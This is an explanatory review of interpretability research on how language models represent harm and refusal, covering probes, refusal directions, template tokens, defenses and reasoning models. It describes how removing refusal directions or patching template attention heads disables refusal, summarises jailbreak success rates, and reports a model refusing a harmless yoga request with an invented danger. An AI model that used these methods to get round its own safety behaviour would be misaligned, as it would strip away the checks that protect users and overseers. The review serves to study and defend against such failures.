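A model that answers a disguised harmful request in English may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and still not refused. Aziz and colleagues distinguished these two failures in other languages. Both produce the same answer, so researchers can't tell them apart by rewording requests. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, and change them to see how that affects the answer. Their results suggest that models often detect harm without refusing, and that refusal depends heavily on a few fixed tokens between the request and the answer.

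### Reading and changing activations

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which carries information about that token and the ones before it. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A property such as harmfulness may correspond to a direction in that space.

As with the refusal directions that Xie and colleagues removed during training, researchers usually find one by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, harmful requests average (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with the activation x = (3, 2) then scores

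x · r = 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

Harmful requests score 4.8 on average, and harmless ones score −0.2. A cutoff halfway between these averages, at 2.3, would classify the new request as harmful. This kind of classifier is called a linear probe.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model might never use it. To test whether a direction affects behavior, researchers change the activation and let the model continue. They can add the direction, or remove it by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

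x − (x · r) r = (3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72)

The result scores 0 on the direction and is otherwise unchanged. Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another, for instance from a run on a harmless request into a run on a harmful one. If the output changes, the copied activations affected it.

### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* applied the first two methods in 2024 to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, it computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

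The reason a model gives for refusing can reveal little about why it refused. In one of the induced refusals, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga and explained that yoga poses can strain the body. That explanation fits the request, but the direction the researchers added caused the refusal.

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as questions that are too incomplete to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing information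 or missing abilities.

Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, while others led to moral judgments or professional disclaimers. Joad and colleagues conclude that which direction is added mainly affects how a model refuses, not whether it does. Their main results are a weak test of this, because they added each direction strongly enough to make Gemma refuse at least 92% of all requests. They do report a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones at lower strengths.

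The differences were larger when directions were removed. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of the refusals of harmful requests, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%. The mixed direction was also the most effective in Llama (70%) and Qwen (87%), although the direction for one single kind reached 74% in Qwen. Averaging over many kinds presumably cancels what is particular to each and leaves what they share. The paper states that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% it reports for that direction in Gemma.

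Joad and colleagues looked for what refusals share by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal. A larger set appeared only with certain subjects or styles, such as short replies saying that the model doesn't understand. The model seems to combine a shared stance of refusal with separate details of topic and style, as compositional behavior requires, but these results don't show how well it judged the request.

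### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so a direction in its activations that separates the two kinds of request could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the exceptions, harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these exceptions grouped with those of other requests by harmfulness. At the last formatting token before the answer, they grouped by whether the model refused.

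Adding either a harm direction from the first position or a refusal direction from the second can make a model refuse. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm direction result is more convincing, because a direction that makes refusal words more likely should also make "No" more likely, whether or not the model represents the request as harmful.

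The harm signal can help detect harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. A classifier built from Qwen2's activations reached 75% accuracy on harmful requests disguised by persuasion, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B reached 17.8%. Zhao and colleagues also report that the signal persisted after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. The signal may begin to form before safety tuning. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory forum report, found that harm directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the tuned model, though directions from later training stages had a much stronger effect.

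Some attacks do seem to keep the model from detecting the harm at first. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured activation along the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful attack. Requests that assigned the model a persona activated only the harm direction, requests rewritten by another model activated only the refusal direction, and harmful requests disguised as programming tasks activated neither. The rewritten requests are hard to reconcile with any simple account of the refusal direction, because the model complied even though that direction was active.

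Once the model began its harmful answer, the harm signal appeared for all three attacks, though more weakly for the programming tasks. Chua and colleagues infer that the model recognizes harmful content while writing it. But they measured each kind of request at the token where its signal peaked, which favors high readings. They also computed the direction by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly track subject matter.

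Training models to raise the harm and refusal signals together, both in the request and early in the answer, cut average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B without increasing false refusals. The result fits the idea that the two signals had been poorly connected, but the training also included explicit refusals, which could account for some of the gain.

### The formatting tokens before an answer

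Chat software places every request in a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. The tokens between the request and the answer are always the same, but the model's activations at those tokens vary with the request.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested how much refusal depends on these template tokens in six tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and compared the activity of the models' attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. With harmful requests, many heads drew less on the request and more on the template. In one head of Llama 3 8B, the focus moved from a noun in the request to the template's word "assistant".

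Attention patterns don't show what affects the output, so Leong and colleagues also used patching. They copied the information that attention heads carry in a run on a harmless request into a run on a harmful one, either at the request's tokens or at the template's. They then used a probe on the final activation, which separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy, to estimate how close the model had come to complying. The estimate changed a lot when they patched a few important heads at the template's tokens, but much less when they patched at the request's tokens, in most models even when they patched many heads.

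The effect carried over to full answers. Replacing part of the template's information while the models generated their answers made them comply with harmful requests about as often as three established attacks did, or more often. This was true even of the two Llama 3 models, which resisted some of those attacks well.

The experiment by Leong and colleagues doesn't show that the models ignore the request, although they call this reliance a shortcut. By the end of the template, a model has already gathered information about the request into the template tokens, and changing the request's own tokens leaves that information in place. A model that fully processed every request and stored the result in the template would therefore give the same result. The weakness is that the information is stored in so few places that anything that disturbs them can disable refusal. When they examined attacks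 on Llama 3 8B, the successful ones had weakened the harm signal at every template position, while the signal recovered in the middle layers when attacks failed.

They also tried to make refusal independent of the template by monitoring the answer with a harm probe and strengthening the harm signal whenever the probe detected it. The success rates of three attacks on Gemma 2 9B fell from 62–94% to 0–12%. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of the most effective attack fell from 57% to 16%.

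### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4 refuse again partway through a harmful answer by inserting a marker that is part of this template. They built two defenses on this effect, both called Any-Depth Alignment. One periodically inserts the marker on a side branch, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. The other inserts the marker and applies a linear probe to its activation, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

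The table shows how often each method stopped Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, as a percentage of requests in four test sets.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qi and colleagues' recovery training | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Marker inserted, model continues | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
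| Marker inserted, probe decides | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on activations sampled every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of answers in 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. Probes on the inserted marker classified new examples with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families, and did much better than probes on the last token the model had written. Inserting only the word "assistant" worked far better than inserting a line break, so interrupting the answer is not enough by itself.

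The signal also became clearer as the answer went on, but only at the inserted markers. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the request. They separated increasingly at markers inserted later, but became more mixed at ordinary tokens. *Bleeding Pathways*, which proposes another defense, describes a similar effect, in which the difference between harmful and safe responses vanishes from a model's activations.

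Some of this increase in clarity is expected, because a longer harmful answer contains more evidence of harm, especially when the request was disguised. The probe might also be detecting subject matter instead of harm, although it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of Gemma's answers to the harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Fine-tuning reduced refusals much more than it reduced the probe's ability to detect harmful answers. Training on harmless instructions for 50 steps cut a recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. The probe still detected over 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps of this training, and about 90% after training on harmful examples.

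### A judgment tied to one place

Leong and colleagues could turn refusal off by changing the information carried by the template tokens, and Zhang and colleagues could turn it back on by supplying those tokens again. These results suggest that a model can still detect harm after its answer has begun, but that this detection affects its output mainly at a fixed position. This would explain why displaced openings work. The model may detect harm compositionally but follow something close to a formula for when to refuse.

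The model may carry a judgment of harm through the answer without acting on it, or it may make a new judgment when the marker prompts it to look back over the text. Zhang and colleagues' results at ordinary tokens favor the second explanation. But Leong and colleagues found that template probes from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B could still identify harmful answers at ordinary tokens, at least over the first 50. The two teams used different answers and methods, so a direct comparison at the same tokens and layers would help settle the question.

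The fixed place also doesn't produce refusal by itself. In a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, inserting the marker restored refusal less reliably, although the probe on the same marker detected nearly all the harm. Training has to connect the model's judgment of harm to refusal at that place, and recovery training can build some connection elsewhere.

### Where reasoning models decide

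A reasoning model's refusal could be determined before, during or after it writes its reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each request and five answers for each piece of reasoning. Whether the models refused varied much less among answers that followed the same reasoning than among all answers to the same request. This difference should not appear if the outcome is settled before the reasoning begins. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the reasoning made the outcome almost certain.

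Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the reasoning the outcome is settled by keeping more and more of the reasoning from the start and having two of the models rewrite the rest. They used 32 requests per model for which different reasoning led to different outcomes, so the results don't describe typical requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled gradually. In a small Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it.

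Small differences in that sentence could reverse the result. For one request, the model complied in essentially all of 15 attempts when the sentence presented the task as something the model was trying to work out, and refused in all 15 when it described someone asking for it. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs responded to the same sentences in broadly the same way. Both models may have learned the link between opening and outcome from DeepSeek-R1. In these cases, writing out reasoning seems to have moved the formulaic opening from the answer to the reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which may explain its more gradual decisions, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

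The signal for refusal can also drop at the end of a model's reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it throughout the reasoning. In models that often answered harmful requests, the predicted chance of refusal rose, leveled off near that of safer models, and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

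The closing tokens are the same in every answer, so any information they carry about the request must come from earlier text through attention. Yin and colleagues traced the drop in the refusal score at these tokens to a small number of attention heads. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%. Training on the 1.7% of safety examples with the largest drops worked about as well as training on the full data set.

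The probe may have learned to detect harmful subject matter as well as an intention to refuse, because its training examples paired refusals of harmful requests with ordinary answers to ordinary requests. Its score might then drop at closing tokens because the text has moved from the harmful subject to punctuation. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since safer models write similar closing tokens without the drop, and disabling the heads changed what the models did.

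One study found a decision in the first sentence, and the other found a drop at the last few tokens. These findings are in some tension because both studies included the same small Llama model. The first sentence might determine whether the drop occurs. Applying Yin and colleagues' probe to pairs of reasoning texts with opposite outcomes would test this.

Removing a refusal direction also works less well on reasoning models than on ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably, and typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems to be harder to separate from their other abilities.

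### Whether models store refusal phrases whole

A refusal direction behaves more like a choice to decline, with the wording settled separately, than like a phrase stored whole, which would be formulaic in the psychological sense. Adding the direction produces a refusal on demand, as a stored phrase would, but the words vary with the context. They can be an apology, a remark about not being human or an invented danger of yoga. When Zhao and colleagues added the direction and asked for a one-word verdict, the model answered "No".

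It is unclear whether the direction represents even that much. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its authors described the direction's effect as shallow because it directly elicits refusal words, and left open whether models have a general concept of declining to answer.

None of these studies tests whether a model stores "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" as a single unit. Most measure activations before the answer begins or average them over many of its tokens. The low first-token entropy that Kim and Kim report shows that the first token of an answer can be nearly certain, but this could be true whether the model stores the sentence whole or computes each word as it comes.

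Llama 3.1 uses three verbs in the frame "I can't * that request". If all three appear when it answers the same request many times, the model is probably choosing the verb when it reaches that slot, filling in a frame rather than retrieving a stored sentence. If each request always gets the same verb, the model may still be retrieving whole sentences.

A stricter test would use probes to check whether the activation at the first word of a refusal already identifies the later words. This would work to some extent for any predictable sentence, so researchers would have to compare the refusal with an equally predictable sentence that the model seldom writes. They could also change the activations partway through the refusal and see whether the model still completes it.
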